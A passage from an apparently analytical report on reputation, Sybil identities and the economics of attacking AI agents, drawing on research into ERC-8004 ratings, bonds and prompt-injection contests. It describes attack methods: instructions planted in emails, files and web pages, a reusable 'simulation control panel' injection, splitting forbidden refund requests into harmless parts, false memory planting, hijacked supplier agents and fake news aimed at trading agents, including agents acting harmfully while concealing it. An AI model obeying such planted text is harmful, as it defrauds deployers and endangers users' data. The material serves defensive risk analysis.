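A whitewasher uses identities one after another, but one party can also run many at once. Computer scientists call these Sybil identities. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) traces the formal problem to John Douceur, who argued in 2002 that without a central authority to limit identities, an attacker can forge as many as it likes.

A refund limit of $6 per account still works against an owner with fifty accounts, as long as each costs $5 to replace, because the total penalty grows with the number of accounts just as the total gain does. Limits that rise with a clean record are weaker, because the owner can open fifty accounts today, use a program to place small honest orders from each, and have fifty clean records in a year. Ratings are weaker still, because the owner can use the accounts to give each other good ratings.

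No formula for combining ratings can be both informative and immune to Sybils if it treats all identities alike. Hu and colleagues cite a 2005 proof of this by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman. An attacker can copy the entire network, ratings included, using fake identities. A formula that uses only the pattern of ratings must then score the copy of the most trusted member as highly as the original. To prevent this, the formula has to start from particular identities that the deployer already has reason to trust.

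### How a good reputation can tempt its owner

Reputation can fail even without fake ratings. Gatta and colleagues model an AI agent that might cheat, and work out when a good reputation makes theft more tempting and how large a bond would prevent it.

The agent's reputation has two parts, both between 0 and 1. F is its rating, and M is its maturity, meaning how much recent evidence stands behind the rating. Together they determine v(F, M), the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent (unrelated to the café's v). In each period the agent receives one of two payoffs:

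Honest work: f × v(F, M) − a × κS × v(F, M) − the cost of doing the work well

Cheating: (θ − κS) × v(F, M) − κR

Here f is the agent's fee per dollar of business, and θ is the share of each dollar it can steal. An agent that cheats forfeits a bond of κS per dollar of business, and a is the cost to an honest agent of locking up each dollar of bond. The last term, κR, is the fixed cost of getting back into business.

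Suppose the largest volume is $1,000 and the agent can steal half of it (θ = 0.5). It charges a 5% fee (f = 0.05), and getting back into business costs $100 (κR = 0.1, as a fraction of the largest volume). With no bond, a top-rated agent makes $400 by cheating once and $50 by working honestly for one period. An agent with $200 of business would steal $100 and spend all of it on getting back in. Leaving out the cost of good work, cheating pays better within a single period once the volume passes $222.

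A large enough bond removes this temptation at every volume. The threshold is

κS = [θ − f − κR/v(1,1)]/(1 − a)

With a = 0.02, it comes to about 0.36. At full volume, a cheat then steals $500, forfeits $357 and pays $100 to return, for a net gain of $43. Honest work pays $50 in fees, minus $7 for locking up the bond, which is also $43.

Gatta and colleagues call this threshold myopic because it ignores the future. They also consider an agent that weighs future income by a factor β, the equivalent of δ in the café example. When reputations change very slowly and there is no bond, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if θ is greater than f/(1 − β), the value of earning the fee on one dollar of business forever. In the example, the two are equal at β = 0.9. If a restarted agent gets only $10 of business, then at β = 0.95 a top-rated agent's honest future is worth $1,000 and cheating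 about $410, so it needs no bond. At β = 0.8, honesty is worth $250 and cheating about $402, and a bond of 17% is enough, less than half the myopic figure.

Bonds also have a drawback besides locking up money. In the model, honest agents put less effort into their work when the bond is larger, because extra business becomes less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore advise setting the bond no higher than deterrence requires.

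Surprisingly, a cheat that keeps its damaged identity may lose less than one that has to start again. In the numerical version of their model, volume is proportional to the square root of F × M. If one terrible review counts for a tenth of the new rating, a top-rated thief falls from F = 1 to 0.9 and keeps 95% of its business. A thief that restarts at F = M = 0.01 keeps 1%. When they solved the model by computer, cheating was generally profitable at fewer reputation levels if cheats had to restart. So a marketplace that averages a theft in with hundreds of good reviews can deter theft less than one where thieves have to change their names.

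Much of this also applies to a dishonest customer. The wholesaler's agent will approve larger refunds for a customer with a good record, a deposit acts as κS, and the price of a new account acts as κR. But in the model, a theft always succeeds and damages the thief's reputation. A customer who tries to cheat a fragile agent succeeds with probability s and gets caught with probability p, so the deposit can be smaller if the agent is robust but must be larger if the deployer misses most cheating. The café's deposit would need to be $162 at p = 0.6 and $245 at p = 0.4.

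### Reputation on three blockchains

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where anyone can list an AI agent and others can rate it, so that agents can assess unfamiliar agents before paying them. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. The registries block an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but an owner can get around this by putting a little money into a second wallet and rating the agent from there.

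| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

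One fake rating is usually enough to distort an agent's average score. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its own summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Even if the registry allowed only scores from 0 to 100, one extra perfect score would lift the median agent's average above 90. Submitting a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. The median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, or 259 times as much.

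Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed average, which would stop a single rating of −155,000 from dominating the score. But an attacker could still outvote 1,552 honest ratings with roughly as many fake ones, which would cost about $4 at Base prices.

They flagged reviewers as Sybils when the first money in their wallets came from the same source, directly or through a chain of other wallets. This suggests common control but doesn't prove it, because strangers can withdraw money from the same exchange. Some patterns are hard to explain innocently, though. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a single contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions afterward. On all three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

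The registry data support the prediction that free identities make ratings worthless, but they provide much less evidence about theft. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lost money by trusting a fake rating or how many cheats came back under new names, and there was little to steal from agents with a median income of 70 cents. The flagged ratings did not consistently raise agents' scores. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Much of the activity looks like automated filler, and a market with more money in it would probably attract more purposeful fraud.

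### Making fake identities expensive or harmless

One repair is to trust payments instead of reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 66 million payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. To rate an unfamiliar provider for a buyer, Anduin finds other buyers who pay the same providers, then checks who else they pay. An attacker can create fake buyers, but they count only if they spend money at honest providers, and the attacker doesn't get that money back.

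In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating Anduin's ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, about 23 times as much as manipulating a standard recommendation method. But the average buyer in the data had spent only about $37, so fooling one might cost $7. Anduin's top-ranked provider was the one the buyer paid next for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by popularity. However, predicting where buyers will shop gives only indirect evidence that a provider is honest. Anduin also has no basis for ranking providers for a buyer with no history, and it assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses.

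*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits losses instead of trying to improve ratings. Agents extend fixed amounts of trust to each other, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the payer to the payee. If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to a crook, they can have at most $20 at risk with the crook at any time, however many fake identities the crook creates and however much trust those identities extend to each other. A good outcome frees the trust for another payment, while a complaint uses it up permanently. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities.

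Approving a common payment through AgentValve costs 4 to 21 cents. The median payment in Anduin's data was one cent, so AgentValve makes sense only for larger sums. It also depends on a set of trusted agents chosen at the start, and a new provider has to pay one of them to get in, which in effect brings back the entry fee.

A deployer can apply the principle without a blockchain. If the wholesaler earns $30 a month from the café, it can let the agent approve refunds only up to the total profit from that account so far. A $200 refund would need a person's approval for the first six months. The agent's refunds could never exceed what the wholesaler had earned from an account, no matter who was behind it or how many other accounts they had. The dues would be fairly mild for an honest café, which would have to wait for a person to approve a refund if its first delivery was spoiled.

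The third approach is to attach every identity to a legal person. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes markets in which each agent, including any created by another agent, has an unforgeable identifier bound to its owner's verified legal identity. An agent would also post a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks, and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The paper acknowledges that AI judges themselves need protection from manipulation. Without it, a cheat who had manipulated one agent could try to manipulate the judge as well.

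Requiring a legal identity makes it more expensive to start over under a new one, but not impossible. Registering a company is inexpensive in many countries, and people rent out or sell verified accounts. If a deployer checks only the company's name, c may be a few hundred dollars, which is enough to protect a $200 refund but not a $20,000 payment.

### What honest users give up

Anduin can work without asking for reviews because the payments are public. Anyone can see which services a wallet pays for, how often and how much. For a firm, that can amount to publishing its list of suppliers, and a single payment that links the wallet to the firm's name exposes the wallet's whole payment history. AgentValve also publishes whom each agent trusts and how much. Neither system requires a legal name, but users of both give up privacy that a customer with an ordinary account at a wholesaler would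 have.

Schemes based on legal identity collect passports and company records, which thieves can steal, and they shut out people who lack documents. They can also let a marketplace link everything a person's agents do to that person. If the marketplace keeps the records in a ledger that nobody can alter, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest for tracing harm, it cannot remove mistakes or embarrassing purchases.

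One compromise is to let a third party know the legal name while trading partners see only a pseudonym. A marketplace or payment company can verify the café's owner once, show the wholesaler only an account name, and reveal the owner after a proven fraud. The owner then can't easily switch to a new identity, and the wholesaler doesn't need to know who the owner is. Véliz, in *Online Masquerade*, makes a related case for pseudonyms in online speech, where full anonymity makes abuse too easy and people risk too much by dissenting honestly if they are fully identified. The arrangement moves the risk to the marketplace, which has to guard the names and resist using them for other purposes.

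### The same name with a different agent behind it

All of these schemes assume that past behaviour under a name predicts future behaviour. Hu and colleagues argue that this fails for AI agents. An operator can replace an agent's language model, prompt, tools or memory without changing its name. On ERC-8004, the identity belongs to a wallet, so a seller can earn good ratings with a careful model, switch to a cheap or malicious one, and keep the ratings. Someone can also copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and benefit from its resemblance to the original.

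Outsiders can change an agent too. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents just by sending them queries, with a 98.2% success rate. They also point out that punishment teaches an agent little, because its model doesn't learn from experience while in use and its operator can wipe its memory.

The obvious reply is that the deployer should hold the operator responsible, since the operator has the incentives. Firms replace their staff and still have reputations, because the owners lose money when customers leave. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable. They expect it to break down as agents hire other agents through long chains, and to fail entirely for agents that run without an owner. For most deployers in late 2026, the reply seems good enough, provided they deal with the firm and treat its agent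 as its employee. An agent's rating is much less useful when nobody knows who operates the agent.

Their proposed remedy is to tie the identity cryptographically to the agent's exact configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. They admit that it is unclear how small a change should count. If every minor prompt fix does, a supplier that updates its agent each month will always be a newcomer and have to earn trust again after each update. If minor fixes don't count, a dishonest operator will keep its changes small to avoid a new evaluation.

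They also want software to monitor agents continuously, and they argue that this differs from surveillance of people because agents have no privacy interests. But the monitoring would affect the privacy of customers who write to those agents, because software can hardly check a conversation for manipulation without reading it.

A supplier with an excellent record and every reason to stay honest can still endanger the deployer if a stranger hijacks the supplier's agent. The stranger can then use it to send planted instructions to the deployer's agent, which has learned to trust the supplier. The supplier's continuation value doesn't deter the stranger, who has no account to lose.

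## When attacking a fragile agent pays at scale

A stranger with no account to lose still spends time or money on every attempt to manipulate an agent. Many attempts fail, and a success can be worth less in cash than it appears. Someone who attacks for profit will stop if the attacks cost more than they bring in, even if nobody catches them.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain why most Internet users seem to come through each year unharmed, although many take poor precautions. Anyone who knew the name of the owner's dog could get into some bank accounts. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so thieves don't try.

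Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition for a profitable attack as

E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including the failures. C is the average cost, which includes finding victims, carrying out the attack and turning access into money. That last step is often the hard part. Because banks can reverse most transfers, a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who receives the transfer and sends it on in an irreversible form. A mule can handle one or two jobs before payments start to bounce. Herley argues that the shortage of mules limits this business far more than any shortage of passwords.

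A fragile agent may therefore go for years without meeting a serious attacker, as long as attacking agents like it doesn't pay on average.

### The price of one more attempt

Suppose the coffee wholesaler also sells gift cards by email, so a stranger can open accounts and claim refunds without a delivery address. When the wholesaler catches this attacker, they lose only the current identity, which costs c to replace. Each attempt also costs k in labour, computing and fees. The attacker continues while

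s × g > k + p × c

With k = $0.10, p = 0.6, c = $5 and g = $200, the right-hand side is $3.10, so the agent is safe only if s is below 1.55%. Without k, the limit is almost the same, at 1.5%, because the cost of new identities accounts for $3.00 of the $3.10. As c falls towards zero, k becomes the only deterrent.

| Cost of a new identity (c) | Highest safe s if k = $0.10 | Highest safe s if k = $0.01 |
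|---|---|---|
| $167 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| $5 | 1.55% | 1.51% |
| $1 | 0.35% | 0.31% |
| $0.10 | 0.08% | 0.035% |
| $0 | 0.05% | 0.005% |

A tenfold fall in k barely changes the safe success rate when identities cost $5, but lowers it from one in 2,000 to one in 20,000 when they are free. The wholesaler's policy on new accounts therefore largely determines how exposed it is to AI that makes attempts cheaper. If GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% failure rate on injected instructions also applied to false refund claims, it would be low enough to be safe at k = $0.10 only if a new identity cost more than about 53 cents.

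The size of the prize, g, matters just as much. If the wholesaler pays refunds in store credit that resells for half its face value, g falls to $100 and every limit in the table doubles.

In the deployment rule, r jumps when one of these limits is crossed. Strangers who want money have no reason to attack below the limit, but once each attempt makes money on average, they have no reason to stop until they run out of accounts or targets.

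The attacker also has to find a trick that works. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of a software attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the attack. Suppose a trick works 5% of the time on the wholesaler's agent, so that each attempt nets $10 − $3.10 = $6.90 on average. If the trick took $1,000 of work to find, the attacker breaks even after about 145 attempts. If the wholesaler notices the pattern and changes its agent after 50, the attacker loses about $655.

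### Attacking everyone or choosing targets

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. Spam, mass phishing emails and computer viruses are scalable. Herley told a 2010 workshop that when costs grow this slowly, "you attack everyone as often as possible", according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

The cost of a non-scalable attack grows in proportion to the number of targets. Examples include guessing a password from facts about its owner and persuading a victim over weeks of correspondence. The attacker reaches far fewer people, so each one has to be worth more than average. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) points out that the attacker must also be able to tell from the outside who is worth the effort.

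Viable targets, meaning those where an attack would work and produce more money than it costs, are hard to pick out when they are rare. Suppose one target in 10,000 is viable and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay. The attacker then needs a sign that is about 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest. In a population of a million, 100 targets are viable. If half of those show the sign, and only one in a thousand of the others do, the attacker is left with 50 viable targets and about 1,000 useless ones, or roughly one viable target in 21.

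For comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms, which come back positive about 14.5 times as often in women who have breast cancer as in women who don't. Doctors had decades of data to improve that test, but an attacker whose victims are rare has to find many of them before learning what they have in common.

Rarity protects weak targets more than one might expect. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley works through a case where a success earns nine times what a failure costs. If the share of viable targets falls from 10% to 1%, the number of victims falls about 24-fold, because the attacker has to stick to the surest prospects and skip other viable targets. Scammers say they are from Nigeria for the same reason. An absurd email puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends time only on people who are likely to pay.

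An attacker can skip the search if failures are cheap enough. Herley shows that attacking everyone is profitable when

d > C/(G + C)

where d is the share of targets that are viable, G is the net gain from each of those and C is the cost of attacking one that isn't. With one viable target in 10,000 and a gain of $200, C has to be below two cents. No human con artist can hold a conversation for that.

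### What AI does to the attacker's costs

Herley listed spear phishing, in which the attacker writes to each victim using facts about that person, as a non-scalable attack. Language models can now write these emails without human effort. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that generating them from people's public social media posts costs 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email, and less than one cent in the most expensive setting. This is under the two-cent limit, but it excludes the cost of collecting the posts, sending the emails, dealing with replies and getting the money.

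Carlini and colleagues argue that language models let attackers tailor attacks to millions of people. Previously, attackers had to choose between one crude attack on millions of people and a tailored attack on a target such as a bank. Models make mistakes, but that matters much less to a criminal than to a hospital. If 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses about 10% of the takings.

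Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, for anything valuable, as a thief might after breaking in. A standard scanning tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50, and nearly a third of its hits were false. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5% false, but cost $60 to $100. The model was worth the extra money only if a password would sell for more than about 40 cents. The researchers concluded in May 2025 that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. They expected this to change, since one small model already had higher precision than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

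Some evidence suggests that AI also raises the yield. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, compared crypto scams with and without links to sellers of AI tools. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the AI-linked scams took $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for the others, and produced 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89. If both groups operated for equally long, the AI-linked scams earned about half as much per transfer, as one would expect if cheap attempts make smaller prizes worth pursuing.

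The comparison can't show that AI caused the difference. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis identified the AI users from blockchain payments for AI tools. Scammers who buy such tools may have been larger and better organized to begin with, and this method misclassified scammers who paid for a chatbot with a credit card as non-users.

### Why agents may be easier targets than people

Most people delete strange messages, so the sender learns nothing, but a customer-service agent answers everyone, usually within seconds, and its answer shows how close the trick came to working. The attacker no longer needs a sign that is 500 times more common among viable targets, because testing each agent takes only a message. They can also rent the same language model and practise on it where the deployer can't see the failures.

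Many deployers also use the same few models, so an attack discovered against one agent can work against many others. The best evidence comes from a three-week public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Contestants planted instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a code file. An attempt succeeded if the agent did something harmful and did not reveal it in its final answer. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their makers have since replaced both models.

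The prize pool was $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt and $4.63 per success. Many contestants presumably took part for fun or for standing among their peers, so hired labour would cost more. Even so, at a prize of $200 the 0.5% success rate is worth $1 per attempt, several times what the organizers paid. With free identities, an attacker could have made money from the most robust model in the contest. At $5 per identity, the attacker would have lost money on it but not on Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a real attacker usually can't, so these rates are on the high side.)

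One contestant wrote a template that presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier contest, in which a single injection made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of the tasks.

Dziemian and colleagues also took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A deployer with a cheap model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against much better ones, while a deployer with the most robust model can ignore many of the attacks in circulation.

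Dishonest customers can reuse their scripts too. For *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 scripts in which customers try to talk a service agent into refunds and other concessions, and ran them on five models. Airline support was the easiest of ten lines of business to exploit. The most reliable technique was to split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and have the agent put them together. Zhang scored only the agent's first reply, and the agents had no tools, so the results show what a model will agree to, not what a company would have paid out. The scripts are public, so anyone can reuse them for free.

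In the wholesaler example, the attacker spent $1,000 finding the trick and lost money because a single wholesaler shut the trick down after 50 attempts. If 100 wholesalers run the same agent and each takes 50 attempts to react, the attacker makes 5,000 attempts and clears $33,500, even though no wholesaler has become weaker or slower. A deployer that judges its risk from its own size and record will miss this added risk, because the attacker can profit from every firm with the same weakness.

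In Herley's model, variety among targets sharply reduces how many of them an attacker can profitably reach. If 1% of targets are viable and all of these share one weakness, the attacker can profitably reach 34% of them. If they instead had 20 different weaknesses, each needing its own attack, the attacker would reach under 2%, a 17-fold drop in victims even though just as many people are vulnerable. Deployers can't easily arrange this variety among themselves, since each has good reason to buy the best model. But they can vary the parts they control, such as refund procedures and the checks that follow an agent's decision, so that a script that works at one firm fails at the next.

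Agents that read the same source are even cheaper to attack. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) simulates trading agents that read a news feed where an attacker has planted a false story, such as one about a chief executive's arrest. A language model writes the story for less than a cent, and each additional agent that reads it costs the attacker nothing. In a test on past market data, one story caused about $16,000 of trades per agent.

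### What still holds attackers back

*Fake News, Real Crashes* estimates that someone who traded ahead of the agents would make about $10 per agent, not the $16,000 in those trades. A thousand agents would still bring in $10,000 from text that cost one cent to write, but the attacker would need a brokerage account, and brokers know their customers' names. Refunds and purchases are also hard to profit from wherever the deployer or a payment company can reverse them before the attacker has spent the money.

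Scalable attacks are also easy to notice. Herley points out that an attack that reaches millions alerts both defenders and rival criminals, who will compete for the same victims. Because firms using the same model share its weakness, one fix by the model's developer can then protect them all. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models so that it could make such fixes. A fix helps more the sooner it arrives. During the contest, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts on every model, so an agent that nobody fixes keeps paying out. A careful attacker may also make a few small claims at each of many firms, so that no firm sees enough to raise the alarm.

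Defenders are automating as well. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used one language model to write attacks and another to judge them. They kept the best of 240 tries for each training example, then trained models to ignore these attacks. They tested a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 80 office-type tasks, with up to 800 attack attempts per task. Attacks succeeded on 7 tasks, compared with 63 under the best earlier training method. Training took only seven hours on eight processors because they reused attacks saved from training a smaller model.

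If each attempt costs the attacker one cent and the attacker makes all 800 attempts on every task, the campaign costs $640, or about $10 per success under the earlier method and $91 under the new one. A cost of $91 would deter an attacker who wants a $50 discount but not one who wants a $200 refund. The new training also doesn't address customers who lie, because Chen and colleagues assume that the user is honest and only the documents are hostile.

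Herley suggests another defence, planting decoys, that seems well suited to agents. A wholesaler could run extra chat agents that fall for every known trick and hand out discount codes that fail at the checkout. The attacker can't tell a decoy from a fragile agent until they have paid for the attempt and tried to spend the code. Herley calculates that when viable targets are already rare, making them ten times rarer can reduce the number of victims more than a thousandfold. The effect would be smaller against attackers whose attempts cost almost nothing.

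So far, few criminals seem to have found agents worth attacking, at least on the open web. Google searched for planted instructions in a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, and reported in April 2026 that it found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and notes asking AI systems to keep away. Attempts to steal data were few and crude. But malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects more as agents become more valuable to hijack and attackers automate.

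These results fit the profit condition, because many agents were vulnerable but hardly anyone seriously attacked them. However, Google began by searching for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI", so it would have missed attacks that used less familiar wording. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private emails and customer-service chats, where an attacker with a working method would be more likely to use it.

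### Attackers who don't want money

Herley's model covers only people who attack for profit. Carlini and colleagues also set aside attackers with other motives, but they list several kinds. Some are curious, like the creator of the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the Internet. Some are driven by ideology, like the hackers who relabelled the US Department of Justice's website the "Department of Injustice" in 1996. Others want to disrupt a service or steal secrets for a government.

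The model's most important limit doesn't apply to these attackers, because they have nothing to cash out. Herley notes that someone who wants only recognition is done as soon as they get in and take a few screenshots. Google found several websites with hidden instructions telling any visitor's AI assistant to delete all the files on the machine. Google thought the instructions were unlikely to work, but whoever wrote them would have earned nothing even if they had worked.

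For such people, g is the satisfaction they get. Suppose someone would give a dollar for a screenshot of the wholesaler's agent promising free coffee for life. If the chat window needs no login and a try costs ten cents, they will keep going as long as the trick works more than one time in ten. A fragile agent that gives in half the time is well above that threshold. Once they post the screenshot, people who do want money can copy the trick without having to find it themselves.

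Requiring an account would deter some people who are only curious, but it would do little against someone with a serious grudge, who may gladly spend more than the damage is worth. The deployer can still limit what that person can destroy by keeping backups and by not letting an agent that talks to strangers delete anything.

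## Experiments with people and records from human markets

Economists have tested these predictions by giving people real money and a chance to cheat each other. Others have collected records from markets where cheating is easy, from eBay to sites that sell illegal drugs. In most of this work, the seller can cheat by taking a buyer's money and sending nothing. The buyer corresponds to a deployer's agent, and the seller to the counterparty.

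### Strangers, rated strangers and partners

In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004), 144 students traded with each other for 30 rounds. The buyer and seller in each trade started the round with 35 cents each. The buyer could keep the money or spend it on an item worth 50 cents to the buyer. If the seller shipped the item, at a cost of 20 cents, both finished the round with 50 cents. If the seller kept the money without shipping, the seller finished with 70 cents and the buyer with nothing. Buyers therefore gained on average only if sellers shipped more than 70% of the time.

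Each student traded in one of three markets. In the strangers market, no buyer met the same seller twice or knew anything about a seller's past. The feedback market worked the same way, except that the buyer's screen showed every shipping decision the seller had made. In the partners market, the same two people traded throughout and took turns as buyer and seller.

Sellers in the strangers market shipped only 36% of orders, and buyers soon lost interest. Over the 30 rounds, buyers bought 37% of the time there, 56% of the time in the feedback market and 83% of the time in the partners market. The feedback market completed 2.8 times as many trades as the strangers market, and the partners market completed 1.8 times as many as the feedback market. (Each market ran only three sessions, and the difference in buying between strangers and feedback was only marginally significant.)

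In the feedback and partners markets, trade held fairly steady until the last two rounds and then collapsed, roughly as the café's arithmetic predicts. A seller gained an extra 20 cents by keeping the money, while each later trade was worth 15 cents to each partner, so it took at least two remaining trades to keep a seller honest. By strict backward reasoning, however, nobody should have traded at all, because everyone knew that the game had 30 rounds.

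Standard theory predicts that ratings will work as well as partnership, because the buyer sees the seller's full record either way. Bolton and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Somebody has to buy first from a seller with no record. In the feedback market, people who did so ended up with 31 cents on average, 4 cents less than if they had kept their money, and what they learned mostly helped other buyers. A partner who took the same risk ended up with 40 cents and could use the information in later rounds.

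Buyers also let one seller's behaviour affect how they treated the next. In the feedback market, when a seller had shipped the last order, buyers bought from that seller about 67% of the time if their own last purchase had arrived, but 58% of the time if another seller had just cheated them. An honest seller therefore loses business when other sellers cheat, and has less reason to be honest.

A deployer should therefore expect more from regular business with the same counterparty than from shared ratings, even accurate ones. The software in this experiment recorded every shipment truthfully, which no real rating system does.

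### How much future people need

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played the prisoner's dilemma. Some played each partner only once. Others kept the same partner, and after each round the game continued with some probability, which corresponds to δ in the café example.

The table shows their estimates of the percentage of players who cooperate in the first round with a new partner. In the game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 1.5 and the victim gets −0.5.

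| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In theory, players in this game can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one in three. Beginners hardly responded to how likely another round was. By the fifteenth game, four players in five cooperated when the relationship was likely to last, compared with one in five when it wasn't. A deployer can therefore learn little about customers' later behavior from how they treat a new agent in its first weeks. If the relationship is unlikely to last, some customers who start out honest will learn that they gain more by cheating.

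The prospect of enough future dealings makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. Across all the experiments, only 49% of players cooperated at the start of the seventh game when cooperation was possible in theory, compared with 14% when it was not.

Much of the remaining variation depends on how much a player loses by cooperating with a cheat. Two of the experiments had the same 87.5% chance of another round and similar gains from cheating. In one, a victim lost a third of a point, and 86% of players cooperated. In the other, a victim lost 3.5 points, and only about a third of players cooperated. Suppose a player thinks the partner will either cooperate until someone cheats or always cheat. Cooperating is the better choice in the first game if the player sees at least a 5% chance that the partner is the cooperative type, and in the second if that chance is at least 35%.

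The café's owner faces a milder version of this problem. Honesty could cost the owner money if the wholesaler refuses to honour a discount its agent promised, or rejects a true claim about spoiled beans. If that happens often, the owner has less reason to protect the relationship. A deployer that wants honest counterparties should therefore keep the promises its agent was authorised to make, even when they turn out to be expensive.

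Most people in these experiments seem to have cooperated because it earned them more money. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people who gave more money to a stranger in a separate test cooperated more only in games where the prospect of future rounds couldn't sustain cooperation. Few players cooperated in a round they knew was the last, even with a partner they knew had cooperated.

Still, some people are honest even when they gain nothing by it. Sellers shipped 36% of orders to strangers, though this brought them no future business, and some shipped even in the last round. The attempt rate will therefore stay below 100% even where cheating is profitable and safe. But a deployer can't count on the honest share staying constant, since it shrank as participants gained experience in both sets of experiments.

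### When partners keep changing

Most people who deal with a public-facing agent will seldom deal with it again, so the closest experiments reshuffle partners. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, put participants in groups of four and paired them at random each round, with a 95% chance of another round. If both players in a pair cooperated, each got 25 points, and if both cheated, each got 10. If only one cheated, that player got 30 and the other got 5. The experiment had four versions, which differed in what participants could see and do.

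| What participants could see or do | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| See their own partner's choices, without names | 59.5% |
| See everyone's choices, without names | 58.6% |
| See their own partner's choices, without names, and pay 5 points to fine that partner 10 | 74.2% |
| See everyone's choices, with identities | 81.5% |

Knowing how much cheating went on didn't help participants unless they also knew who was cheating. A deployer should therefore expect little benefit from publishing its fraud rate, or warning its staff that fraud is rising, unless it also keeps records tied to particular customers.

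Fines worked nearly as well as letting group members identify each other, even though in theory nobody should have spent points to impose them. But fines used up points, so groups with fines achieved 65% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 82% for groups whose members could identify each other.

Cooperation was 59.5% in anonymous groups of four with generous payoffs, but only 23.6% in anonymous groups of 14. An experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, which used groups of 6 and 14 and payoffs that rewarded cooperation less, produced average cooperation of 6.3%, according to Camera and Casari. Camera, Casari and colleagues (2013) later found in *Money and Trust Among Strangers* that cooperation falls in larger groups even when payoffs and the ability to observe others stay the same. Kandori's mechanism, in which one act of cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started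 it, is possible in theory but seems too weak to protect an agent that serves thousands of people.

The effect of shared records also depends on whether people act on what happened to somebody else. Dal Bó and Fréchette reanalysed the second round of the version with identities. When participants met the same partner again, 96% cooperated if that partner had cooperated with them and 40% if the partner had cheated them. When they met someone new, 89% cooperated if that person had treated somebody else well and 62% if that person had cheated somebody else. Participants reacted about half as strongly to cheating when somebody else was the victim. A wholesaler that uses a shared fraud list may likewise be tempted to give a listed café another chance because the café cheated a different supplier. If members want the list to deter fraud, they should agree in advance on what each will do when a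 name appears on it.

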